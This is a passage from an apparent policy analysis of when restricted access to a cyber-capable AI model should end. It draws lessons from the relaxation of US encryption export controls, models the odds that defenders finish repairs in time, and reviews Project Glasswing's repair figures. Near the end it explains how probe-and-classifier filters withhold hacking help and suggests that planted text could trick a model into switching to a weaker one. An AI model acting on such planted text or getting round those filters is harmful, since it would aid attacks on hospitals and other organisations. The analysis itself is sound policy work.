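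| 12 months | 7 April 2027 | Not yet known |

The three-month date would have been too early. Opus 4.6 had done far worse than Mythos Preview in Anthropic's Firefox test, so a model at Opus 4.6's level was no substitute for Mythos Preview. On the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 reached only step 11 of 32 on average.

GLM-5.3, if it counts as the substitute, arrived around 28 August, a little under five months after the announcement. Ending the restriction at six months would then have been about six weeks too late, and ending it at twelve months would be more than seven months too late. Testing also took time. CAISI published its assessment about three weeks after the weights came out, and Anthropic published its own twelve days later.

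Whether GLM-5.3 counts depends on how the condition is worded. The condition might require an open model to reach at least 80% of Mythos Preview's success rate at building complete exploits. GLM-5.3 had 50 successes to Mythos Preview's 56, or 89%. If the attempts were independent, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 127%, and attempts on the same flaws make the real uncertainty wider. The condition should specify whether the measured ratio or the bottom of that range must reach 80%.

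The answer would be different under Epoch AI's cyber index, where GLM-5.3 scores 160, below Mythos Preview's 165. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

The evidence on complete attacks is also mixed. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 finished 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. That should concern poorly defended companies. It doesn't show that GLM-5.3 can replace Mythos Preview for a long operation, because showing that would require testing both models on the same scenarios.

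Mythos Preview's ability to write browser exploits from known flaws was probably no longer scarce by October, but its advantage in longer attacks was still uncertain. Access terms that listed the two abilities separately could have ended the restriction on the first and kept the restriction on the second under review.

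## How export controls on cryptography were relaxed

For decades the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. It gave up most of that control in January 2000, after eight years of smaller concessions. Senior intelligence officials had accepted that encryption would eventually spread and wanted to delay its spread. Delay is also the usual reason for restricting an AI model.

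An encryption key is a string of ones and zeros, and an outsider who wants to read a well-encrypted message has to try one key after another. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find as a 40-bit key.

In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, built a machine that tried 88 billion keys a second. The table shows how long it would have needed for the key lengths that mattered in this dispute.

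| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 12.5 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 6.6 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^20 years |

On average, a search finds the key after trying half of the possible keys. Faster computers eventually make it practical to try every 64-bit key, but no foreseeable increase in speed would do the same for 128-bit keys.

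### Eight years of concessions

Before 1983, every export of encryption needed its own licence from the State Department, which kept the list of munitions and took advice from the NSA. Licences took weeks or months and had to name the final customer, whom software companies selling through dealers often didn't know. Diffie and Landau (2005) point out in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the munitions law also took no account of whether a ban would work. Officials could block a sale even if the buyer could easily get the same thing elsewhere.

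In 1992 the software industry won quick export approval for mass-market programs with 40-bit keys, provided they used one of two ciphers from the company RSA Data Security. The programs could use public keys of up to 512 bits for key exchange, the step in which two computers agree on a key. Public keys have to be much longer than ordinary keys to give the same protection. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study Congress had requested, found no analytical basis for the 40-bit figure and described it as most likely a political compromise.

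The government then offered stronger encryption in return for access to the keys. In 1993 it proposed a standard called Clipper, with 80-bit keys that federal agencies would hold in two parts. Few customers wanted it. In 1995 the government offered to ease exports of 64-bit software if an approved agent held a spare key. Such schemes were called "key escrow", but the term acquired such a bad reputation that officials began to say "key recovery" instead.

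In October 1996 the Clinton administration announced that the Commerce Department would take over export controls on commercial encryption. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) followed on 30 December. The administration exempted encryption from Commerce's foreign availability test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. It also gave the Justice Department a vote on export policy. Some State Department licensing staff moved to Commerce.

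The 1996 policy let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop versions with key recovery. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length. If nobody acted, the 56-bit allowance would lapse on 1 January 1999 and the stricter rule would return.

The government abandoned this bargain in September 1998. It allowed exports of 56-bit products to nearly every country after a single technical review, without requiring any promise about keys. It also extended the favourable treatment of banks to insurers, health organisations and, with some limits, online merchants. The Bureau of Export Administration published *Encryption Items* (1998) on 31 December, the day before the old allowance would have ended. By then customers around the world expected 128-bit keys, and Diffie and Landau call the change "too little, too late".

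That same month, the United States persuaded the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, to stop exempting mass-market encryption software with keys longer than 64 bits from their common rules. The United States was therefore relaxing its own controls while trying to limit the foreign supply that made them ineffective. But each country could still decide how to apply the new rule.

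On 16 September 1999 Vice President Al Gore announced that key length would no longer be a major factor in deciding what companies could export. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) took effect on 14 January 2000 and allowed companies to sell encryption of any strength to private buyers almost anywhere after one technical review. Companies could also sell foreign governments "retail" products, meaning widely available ones that needed little support from the seller. People who published source code, the human-readable form of a program, generally only had to send the bureau a copy or a web address.

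The January rule also let an exporter ship to private buyers if the bureau had not objected within 30 days of the exporter filing a complete request. Previously, the exporter had to wait for a licence. The bureau could still hold up a shipment if its review was not proceeding "in an appropriate fashion", a phrase that Diffie and Landau considered vague enough to allow discrimination between companies.

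### Why the government gave way

Several pressures built up at once, and the evidence for each as a cause varies in strength.

In 1996, a National Research Council committee recommended freeing 56-bit encryption products for export, raising that limit periodically as technology advanced, and keeping some controls to "buy time" for the security agencies. Thirteen of the committee's sixteen members had security clearances, and those thirteen concluded that people could debate the policy reasonably without classified information. This weakened the argument that critics would support the controls if they knew the secrets.

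Diffie and Landau saw no immediate effect on policy from the study. The government took two more years to allow 56-bit products to be exported without conditions, so the study probably strengthened the opposition more than it changed officials' minds.

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers stronger than the 56-bit standard. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned for looser rules, paid for part of the survey.

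A count like this doesn't measure how good the products were or how many people used them. When the National Research Council examined an earlier version of the survey, the surveyors had brochures for more than 800 products but had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products. One British product, according to its manual, allowed keys of a single character. The committee did not think comparable American products were better on average, but it doubted that stand-alone products would spread as widely as encryption built into ordinary software. In January 1996 a government study had found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption built in.

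The German company Brokat provides better evidence of a working substitute. It offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in exported American browsers. Hoffman and colleagues quote a government advisory committee as saying that Brokat had half of the European internet banking market by September 1998. American companies were losing customers for a whole class of software because the government would not let them include stronger encryption in their exports.

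The Electronic Frontier Foundation built a code-breaking machine for less than $250,000, and in July 1998 it found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. This was somewhat lucky, because the machine had tried only about a quarter of the keys, but trying all of them would have taken less than ten days. Officials had been saying that the job needed multimillion-dollar networks of computers and months of work.

The machine also discredited the National Research Council's 1996 forecast that 56-bit keys would be good enough for most purposes for another decade. The council had assumed that only very well-funded organisations could break them, and that computers doubled in speed every 18 months. At that pace, ordinary computers would take 24 years to make up the difference between 40 and 56 bits.

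The foundation got around this by designing its own chips. In January 1996, a student had broken a 40-bit key using an $83,000 graphics computer. That computer tried about 830,000 keys a second, or ten per dollar of hardware. The foundation's 1998 machine tried about 350,000 keys a second per dollar. The two machines attacked different ciphers, so the comparison is rough, but faster general-purpose computers explain very little of such a large difference.

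The machine showed that the products companies were allowed to export no longer protected their users. This made the harm done by the restriction clearer, although the machine didn't make strong encryption any easier to obtain abroad. Two months later the government relaxed export controls on 56-bit products, which anyone with $250,000 could now break. In January 1999 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (1999) and a worldwide team of volunteers found another 56-bit key in under 23 hours.

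In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and in 1997 that the Commerce Department's rules unconstitutionally restricted that speech. An appeals court agreed, two to one, in May 1999, four months before Gore's announcement.

That timing makes the case a plausible cause of the change. However, the court withdrew its opinion on 30 September to rehear the case, and the government issued the new rule before the rehearing took place. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the case ended in 2003, when the judge found that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue. As with the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, the government changed the restriction before a higher court could decide whether it was lawful.

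Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to put encryption programs on a website, lost in the trial court in 1998. An appeals court reversed the ruling in April 2000, three months after the new rule, so the reversal can't have caused the rule change. In a third case, the government let Philip Karn export a book of encryption code but not a disk containing the same code. Karn argued that the code was already available abroad, but the judge declined to consider this, calling it a foreign policy matter.

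By 1999 the SAFE bill, which would have freed most encryption exports, had 258 co-sponsors in the US House of Representatives, well over half of its members. Five committees had approved versions of it, although two of those versions would have kept strict controls. The president had threatened to veto earlier versions, and overriding a veto would have taken 290 House votes if every member voted.

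Diffie and Landau report that the bill was heading for a full House vote when the administration announced similar changes. By changing its own regulation, the administration kept the power to change it again, which it would have lost under the bill. This best explains why the government acted when it did, in September 1999.

**Business and electronic commerce.** American software companies made about half of their sales abroad and had complained for years about the expense of selling a separate version at home. As the internet grew, banks, shops and their customers came to need encryption too. Gore was also running for president and needed support from Silicon Valley. Diffie and Landau, who worked for the computer company Sun Microsystems, describe the internet as the most conspicuous cause of the change.

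They also describe how intelligence agencies lost enthusiasm for the government's proposals. Officials had increasingly defended the controls in public as a way to catch terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, and their proposals came to suit the police, who wanted access to particular messages under a court order. The proposals no longer met the needs of the intelligence agencies, which wanted to collect foreign traffic in bulk without being noticed.

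Electronic commerce probably made a large relaxation of the controls unavoidable, and the House bill probably determined when it happened. Both campaigns drew their evidence from the foreign products and the broken keys.

### A sunset condition for 1992

If the government had attached a sunset condition to the 40-bit limit in 1992, it could have chosen any of several events described above, with very different results.

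| Possible condition | When it was met | Time until January 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone abroad publishes a cipher with 128-bit keys | By 1991 | The whole period |
| Foreign companies sell stand-alone products stronger than 40 bits | By mid-1995 | At least four and a half years |
| A foreign company wins a large market with strong encryption built into other software | Between January 1996 and September 1998 | 16 months to four years |
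| An outsider breaks a 40-bit key | Summer 1995 | About four and a half years |
| An outsider breaks a 56-bit key with one machine | July 1998 | 18 months |

A condition based on published ciphers would already have been met when the restriction began, because Swiss researchers had published IDEA, a cipher with 128-bit keys. But few people can turn a published cipher into secure software. Officials mainly wanted to keep encryption out of everyday communications, so the condition about built-in encryption fits their purpose best.

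There is no exact date for when that condition was met, but 1997 is a reasonable guess, since Brokat barely existed in 1994 and had half its market by September 1998. That would make the overrun two to three years. Critics who thought stand-alone products were enough would put it at nearly five.

The conditions about broken keys instead test whether legitimate users can protect themselves with the encryption the restriction allows. They would have been useful for raising the limit on key length. Diffie and Landau estimated that a personal computer in 1992 could already find a 40-bit key in about a month, so even the first limit would have failed a demanding version of this test.

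Court rulings, bills and lobbying can end a restriction, but they make poor sunset conditions because they don't show whether the reason for the restriction still holds. The volume of online trade could have been measured, but someone would still have had to decide how much trade justified losing a source of intelligence.

In 1999, Congress considered a law that would relax export controls on encryption when foreign substitutes were available. A supporter of the PROTECT bill told a U.S. Senate hearing that the bill would permit the immediate export of strong encryption whenever foreign products were equally strong. Congress passed neither PROTECT nor SAFE.

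The administration did make one promise of this kind. In the January 2000 rule, it said that if the European Union freed encryption exports among its members and certain other countries, it would make sure American exporters were not at a disadvantage. European ministers announced such a change in June, and the administration responded about a month later, on 17 July. The regulation followed in October.

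### What the government kept

The January 2000 rule kept many of the existing controls. Most products still needed a technical review, and many exporters had to report their sales. Sales to foreign governments required a licence for products that did not count as retail, including equipment for protecting large communications networks. The rule also kept the restrictions on exports to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.

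Diffie and Landau consider this a clever compromise. National communications networks were the main target of American eavesdropping, so the government kept control over the products that would have interfered with it most, while giving ordinary customers nearly everything they wanted.

In October 2000, a further version of the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* removed the 30-day wait and the distinction between government and private buyers for the European Union and eight other countries. But the Bureau's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* still described the policy as based on review before sale, reporting afterwards, and licences for strong encryption going to foreign governments and militaries.

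Later changes reduced the paperwork further. In 2010 the Commerce Department let companies classify many products themselves and report once a year. In 2021 it stopped requiring notice of published source code that used standard encryption. Diffie and Landau had written by 2005 that these notices seemed to serve little purpose, since the intelligence agencies presumably watched the web anyway. The notice requirement lasted 21 years, probably because emailing a notice was too small a burden for anyone to campaign against.

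### The flaws of 2015

The controls did further damage 15 years after the government relaxed them. In the 1990s, software makers built weak "export-grade" encryption into browsers and servers so that American programs could communicate with the versions sold abroad. The export rules were no longer a reason to keep it after January 2000, but many software makers left it in because removing it could break connections to old software and keeping it seemed harmless.

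In March 2015, researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK. An attacker positioned between a browser and a website could alter the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The website then sent a 512-bit key, the longest that the 1992 rules had allowed, and a faulty browser accepted it. The attacker could break that key with roughly $100 of rented computing and then read or change the traffic. About a quarter of web servers offering encrypted connections would still supply these keys.

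Logjam, disclosed that May, affected another method of key exchange. The weakness was in the protocol that browsers and servers shared, so the attack didn't depend on a faulty browser. Many servers used the same 512-bit number in their calculations. After a week of computing on that number, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

Both flaws endangered people with modern software, including Americans, whom the export rules were never meant to restrict. We know much more about how many websites were vulnerable than about whether criminals ever exploited the flaws. Still, anyone ending a restriction should also set a date for removing the weakened version it created.

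### What the delay was worth

Officials told the National Research Council's committee that electronic eavesdropping would inevitably become less productive, and they wanted to delay that. Licensing also let them examine new products and influence their design, because every company that wanted to export encryption had to ask for permission.

The delay could be valuable even though strong ciphers already existed, because bulk collection depended more on encryption being rare than on it being weak. Intelligence agencies collected far more traffic than they could store, and their equipment had only a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. When most messages were readable, the equipment could sort them by content, and the few encrypted ones stood out. Diffie and Landau argue that if people had encrypted even a few percent of the world's communications, weak 40-bit keys would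 have been a formidable obstacle.

The National Research Council accepted that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and foreign companies had not filled the gap the controls left. But Americans were free to use strong encryption and mostly didn't, so the controls can't explain all of the delay abroad. Major powers also made their own ciphers, which American export rules could not affect.

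There is no public measure of how much intelligence the delay produced. The best evidence that it worked is that Diffie and Landau, who are critics of the policy, conclude that it succeeded for forty of its fifty years. Their conclusion supports the officials' case for the earlier decades, but not for the late 1990s.

### How far the comparison with AI models holds

Restrictions on both cryptography and AI models have mattered least to the most capable adversaries. Foreign intelligence services had their own ciphers in the 1990s, and today they are among the most likely to find a substitute for a restricted AI model. Both restrictions have also affected people they were not aimed at. Netscape, an early browser company, limited the version anyone could download to 40-bit keys because foreigners could download it, and most American users chose that version for convenience. Similarly, the filters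 on a public AI model block a hospital's security team as well as an intruder.

The comparison with AI is weaker for hosted models than for open weights, because encryption software was easy to copy. One copy taken abroad could become millions, and MIT Press printed the source code of the email program PGP in a typeface that scanners could read easily. A restriction on a hosted model can remain enforceable as long as nobody steals the weights or builds a substitute.

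Ending a restriction too early also harms different people in the two cases. Strong encryption mainly protects its users, and the government lost the ability to read some messages. A model that writes working exploits can directly help someone attack a hospital. The fact that encryption controls lasted two years too long is therefore a poor reason to end a restriction on an AI model two years sooner, unless attackers can already get the same help from a substitute.

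Key length was also much easier to measure than AI capabilities are. Anyone could calculate how much harder a 56-bit key was to find than a 40-bit one, yet the government still took years to change the limit. Measurements of an AI model's capabilities depend on the task, the budget and the scoring rule, so people who want to keep a restriction have more to argue about.

Developers can remove an old filter on a hosted model from their own servers, whereas nobody could remove export-grade encryption from every browser and website. Until they remove it, the filter may create a weakness similar to FREAK. Some developers route cybersecurity requests from their public models to an older model, so an intruder might plant text in a victim's records that triggers the switch and leaves the victim's security team with a weaker tool.

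Political conditions are less favourable to ending AI restrictions than they were to ending encryption controls. In the 1990s, the companies that made encryption wanted to sell it to everyone and had the money to lobby for years. In 2026, the leading AI developers run most of the restrictions themselves and can charge approved customers while the restrictions last. Rejected applicants and small organisations have the most to gain from wider access, but they are much harder to organise than the software industry was. An AI restriction could therefore stay in place longer after the reason for it has gone than the encryption controls did, even if a substitute arrives within months.

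## Testing whether defenders have used the delay

By 2 November 2026, almost seven months after Project Glasswing began, open-source maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to them, according to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to gain time for such repairs. A delay protects a system only if someone repairs the system before the developer releases the model to everyone or attackers get a substitute for it.

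### The odds of finishing in time

Commey calculates the chance that defenders finish their repairs before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the window ends. The window, when only chosen defenders have the model, lasts t years. Defenders finish their repairs at a constant rate of m per year, so they take 1/m years on average. Sophisticated attackers find a substitute at a rate of s per year, which is the λ from the introduction.

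The chance that defenders finish in a brief interval du at time u is m × e^(−mu) × du. The chance that attackers still lack a substitute at that time is e^(−su). Multiplying the two and adding up the results for every moment from 0 to t gives the chance of success:

m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t))

The first part is the chance that defenders would finish before the attackers if the window never closed. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

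| Length of window | m = 2.5, s = 0.95 | m = 0.5, s = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 8% |
| 6 months | 60% | 10% |
| 1 year | 70% | 11% |
| No limit | 72% | 11% |

The middle column uses Commey's illustrative rates, at which defenders take about five months on average and attackers just over a year. Extending the window from three months to a year raises the chance of success by 28 percentage points, but any further extension adds only about 2. Doubling the speed of repairs would raise a three-month window's chance of success to 65%, while doubling the window to six months at the original speed would raise it only to 60%.

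The right-hand column is Commey's example of a nearly empty window. Defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, so even an unlimited restriction fails eight times in nine.

If a review after three months finds that neither side has finished, the chance of success in the next three months would again be 42%, because both rates are constant.

Nobody has measured the defenders' rate, so it is an assumption, like the attackers' rate. If GLM-5.3 counts as a substitute for Mythos Preview, it took a little under five months to arrive. If that were the average wait, s would be about 2.5, and a one-year window would succeed only half the time.

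The formula also covers only a single deployment, and it leaves out faulty repairs and leaks from the chosen defenders. Suppose 100 organisations each worked independently at Commey's rate with no time limit. Each would have a 72% chance of finishing before attackers found a substitute, but the chance that all 100 would is about 15%. A condition that requires every defender to be ready will usually fail, so it should state what share must be ready.

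### When a restriction delays defenders more than attackers

Some attackers can get around a restriction in ways that ordinary defenders, such as a small hospital, cannot. A state agency or a rich criminal group may steal the weights, train a copy on the model's answers or buy access through an intermediary. At Commey's rates, defenders without access wait about four and a half months longer for a substitute than sophisticated attackers do.

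Commey proves that, under these assumptions, a restriction gives attackers more time with the capability than shut-out defenders whenever attackers find substitutes faster. Immediate release can favor attackers when defenders find substitutes faster. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, immediate release adds 3.7 times as much to attackers' expected capability after a year as to defenders'.

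Releasing the model may still be the wrong choice even if defenders are slower to find substitutes. The model may be far more useful for attack than for defence, and release also helps casual attackers who would otherwise have had nothing. Commey compared four policies, from controlled access to open weights with few safeguards, under thousands of combinations of assumptions, and each policy was best in some of them. Controlled access was best in 8% of cases when the assumptions varied over narrow ranges and in 32% when they varied over wide ones.

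The formula is therefore more useful for deciding what to measure than for setting a date. Commey recommends tying a window to milestones such as tested repairs, protected systems and help for organisations that could not otherwise install the repairs.

### What Glasswing has repaired

The dashboard covers Anthropic's own scans of open-source software. These were the figures on 2 November.

| Stage | Findings | Share |
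|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% of those found |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 | 94% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13% of those found |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71% of those reported |
| Fixed | 629 | 12% of those reported |

Most of the reported findings (3,225) went to maintainers without an outside firm's review, and the 94% confirmation rate doesn't cover them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate also counts flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

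VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count of 217 fixes. As Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, that is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 includes every reported flaw for which Anthropic knows of a fix. The higher figure better measures repairs, but the ledger's slow growth is still a bad sign. It already listed 202 fixes when Garrity (2026) checked it in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

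The ledger lists more than 1,600 duplicates, a label Anthropic uses when two of its own findings turn out to be the same bug. The duplicates show that the headline number of findings is inflated. They are weak evidence of how quickly others are catching up, although VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, also saw them as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first.

The dashboard's history puts a rough upper limit on how fast maintainers have fixed flaws. On 22 May it listed 1,596 reported flaws in 281 projects, and maintainers had fixed 97 of those flaws, according to a copy quoted by Openwall (2026). Even if all 629 fixes made by November were for those 1,596 flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them in more than 23 weeks. At Commey's rate of 2.5, about two thirds would have been fixed in that time, with the repairs installed.

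The record instead suggests a rate of at most 1.1 a year. With s still at 0.95, a three-month window would have a 22% chance of success and a one-year window a 47% chance. The true rate for real flaws could be higher, because some of the early reports were probably false or duplicates and Anthropic may not know of every fix. But a maintainer publishing a fix is only one step toward protection.

### Companies that fix their own code

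Glasswing's partners are probably doing much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Anthropic reported in May that customers had repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Security, which then ran on a generally available model. Anthropic attributed the speed to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

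However, there is no public count of how many of their 10,000 or more serious flaws the partners have fixed. Cornelißen notes that when a company such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly repairs its own software, the fix doesn't appear on the dashboard. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it while withholding the details. Keeping unrepaired flaws secret is reasonable, but the partners could publish totals without identifying any flaw.

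### From a fix to a protected user

Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. An average over completed repairs leaves out the flaws that are still open, which are likely to take longer to fix. A fairer measure is how long it takes for half of all reported flaws to be fixed. Anthropic's open-source reports had not yet reached that point in November.

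*Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses fixes that reach a project's main code but not the released versions that people use. Once a fix is released, users must still install it. Even flaws that attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch, according to Moody's research reported by Infosecurity Magazine in October.

The number of attacks is harder to interpret. VulnCheck linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited two of them. It took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The low number could also mean that the flaws were fixed in time, that attackers preferred easier targets or that other attacks went unnoticed.

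If the end of restricted access depends on defenders' readiness, that readiness should be measured by how many systems run the repaired version. One way to estimate this is to list the most widely used programs, sample the organisations that depend on them and check which version each one runs. The number of flaws found should not count towards readiness, because it rises whenever somebody runs a better scanner.

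### The shortage of maintainers

Between May and November, the number of reported flaws grew by about 150 a week and the number of fixes by about 23. In May, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic's own reviewers can't keep up either. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

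OSS Scanner, the October service, skips human review so that volunteer projects get their reports sooner. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and acknowledges that many projects are overwhelmed.

Maintainers then have to check the reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had examined 34 by early November, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Nineteen of those were not security flaws, and six were minor ones. One project can't represent all 680, but the result shows how much work a false report can create. Since 26 October, curl has required reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to be made publicly.

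Exaggerated severity ratings make it harder to decide what to fix first. Cornelißen cites a comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. Górny, a Linux packager, describes the flood of reports in *The next circle of security hell* (2026) and adds that maintainers must also check that a proposed fix works and doesn't break something else.

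In August Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software, on top of $4 million in earlier donations. Credits can pay for repairs written by AI, but somebody who knows the software still has to review the repairs.

### The government's clearinghouse

The White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, on 14 July. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as a way to combine findings from government and industry, rank them and coordinate repairs. Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything. *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* (Hsiao, 2026) identifies the main question as whether it can get flaws fixed.

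In August the Treasury and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, launched Gold Eagle, a tool that helps people validate vulnerability reports and spots duplicates, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026). This could save maintainers a lot of time, given how many duplicates Anthropic found among its own reports. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government's promises were overblown, although the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

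The launch announcement said that Gold Eagle had begun receiving and ranking reports, but Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for repair times or harm prevented. No results had been published by early December. Because the clearinghouse receives reports from many sources, it would be a natural place to measure how long repairs take.

### Deadlines for disclosing flaws

Software security already has a rule for when secrecy ends. By convention, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details after 90 days. If the maker releases a fix sooner, the researcher publishes about 45 days after the fix, which gives users time to install it.

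Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* follows the convention of disclosing a flaw after 90 days by default. It covers flaws that Claude finds in open-source software and in closed software that the company has permission to test. The restriction on access to the model that found the flaws has no end date.

Some evidence suggests that disclosure speeds repairs. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang found that disclosing a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Google's Project Zero, a team that enforces a 90-day deadline, reported that vendors took 52 days on average to fix the flaws it found in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. The deadline applied throughout, so it can't explain the improvement by itself, but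 these repair times show that large companies can work within one.

Deadlines seem to help much less when nobody has time to do the work. The 90-day deadline for every flaw Anthropic had reported by 22 May had passed by 20 August, yet maintainers had fixed at most 39% of those flaws by November. A company can assign more engineers as a deadline approaches, but volunteer maintainers often can't. An end date for restricted access would put similar pressure on Glasswing's partners, but the open-source projects they rely on would also need money and people.

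Allowing 45 days for installation assumes that attackers also need time to turn a published fix into an attack. AI now makes that easier. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that projects therefore need to release repairs faster.

### Defenders without access

In June, security leaders called on the US government to lift its export controls on Mythos-class models, arguing that limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage (iTnews, *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*). Their argument also applies to Anthropic's own restrictions, because defenders without access to the model can't use the delay as Anthropic's partners can.

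Anthropic replied to the broader complaint in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, where it cited the lack of safeguards and said the bottleneck was now verifying and repairing flaws. It has since made Mythos 5 scans available to customers through Claude Security.

The bottleneck is a good reason to deny access to those who want to scan other people's open-source software, since more reports would only add to the backlog. But companies have repaired flaws in their own code much faster, so it is a poor reason to deny them access. Without the best model, they can still repair many flaws using a weaker public one, as the Claude Security figures show.

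Scans are less useful during a break-in. For break-ins, Commey suggests an emergency mode that would give identified responders permission for one case only, in an isolated workspace, with a review afterwards. Critical organisations could instead keep a vetted model on their own machines. Either option would protect some of the defenders who are shut out, without ending the restriction for everyone.

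### Why biology takes longer

A software maker can write a fix once and send it to millions of machines overnight. A vaccine has to pass human trials, and then factories have to make every dose and health workers have to deliver it. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December, which was exceptionally fast. But at the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

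Nobody can list every pathogen that someone might make, whereas a scanner can give a software maintainer a list of flaws to repair. Defenders therefore have to prepare for many possible threats, with no obvious finishing point.

If defenders need five years on average to prepare and attackers need five years on average to find a substitute, both rates in Commey's formula are 0.2 per year. A one-year window would then succeed 16% of the time and a five-year window 43%. Long restrictions can therefore be worth much more in biology, where preparation is slow, than in software, but only if substitutes are also slow to arrive.

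A reviewer could measure several kinds of preparation:

- the share of synthetic DNA sold by companies that check their orders, and how many disguised test orders those checks catch
- the number of days between the first infections and their detection, in real outbreaks or in exercises
- the number of protective masks in stock for each essential worker
- the number of days existing factories would need to produce a set number of vaccine doses

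The checks on DNA orders are the best candidate for a sunset condition. Companies can improve them within months, and testers can find out directly whether they work. Vaccine capacity matters at least as much, but it takes years to build and there is no agreement on how much would be enough.

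## Testing whether safeguards can replace restricted access

Good safeguards could let a developer release a model before defenders are ready or a substitute exists. Everyone gets the model, but filters and monitoring withhold its most dangerous help, and verified users get more of that help. The title of BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* (2026) describes this kind of release. Such a release ends the restriction on the model but keeps one on certain abilities, and that remaining restriction needs its own sunset condition.

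### What the filters withhold

In Fable 5.1, a small program called a probe reads the model's internal activity and flags anything that looks related to hacking. A second AI model then helps decide whether to block the request. According to Anthropic's September system card, most blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so Fable is about as capable as that older model on cyber tasks. With the safeguards off, Fable wrote working exploits for an old version of Firefox in 245 of 250 attempts.

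In July Anthropic published a list of what the filters on Fable 5 were meant to block.

| Class of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
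| Benign | Secure coding, responding to break-ins | Allow |

This list contains two possible conditions for ending the restrictions. Anthropic expected to block high-risk work "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors", which is an argument for verified access. It also treats searching for flaws as high-risk only if other widely available models can't easily find the same flaws. As rival models improve, more of this work should become low-risk under the same rule, although Anthropic would still have to retrain the filters.

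### Four things to measure

The pass marks in this table are illustrations, and no developer or government has adopted them.

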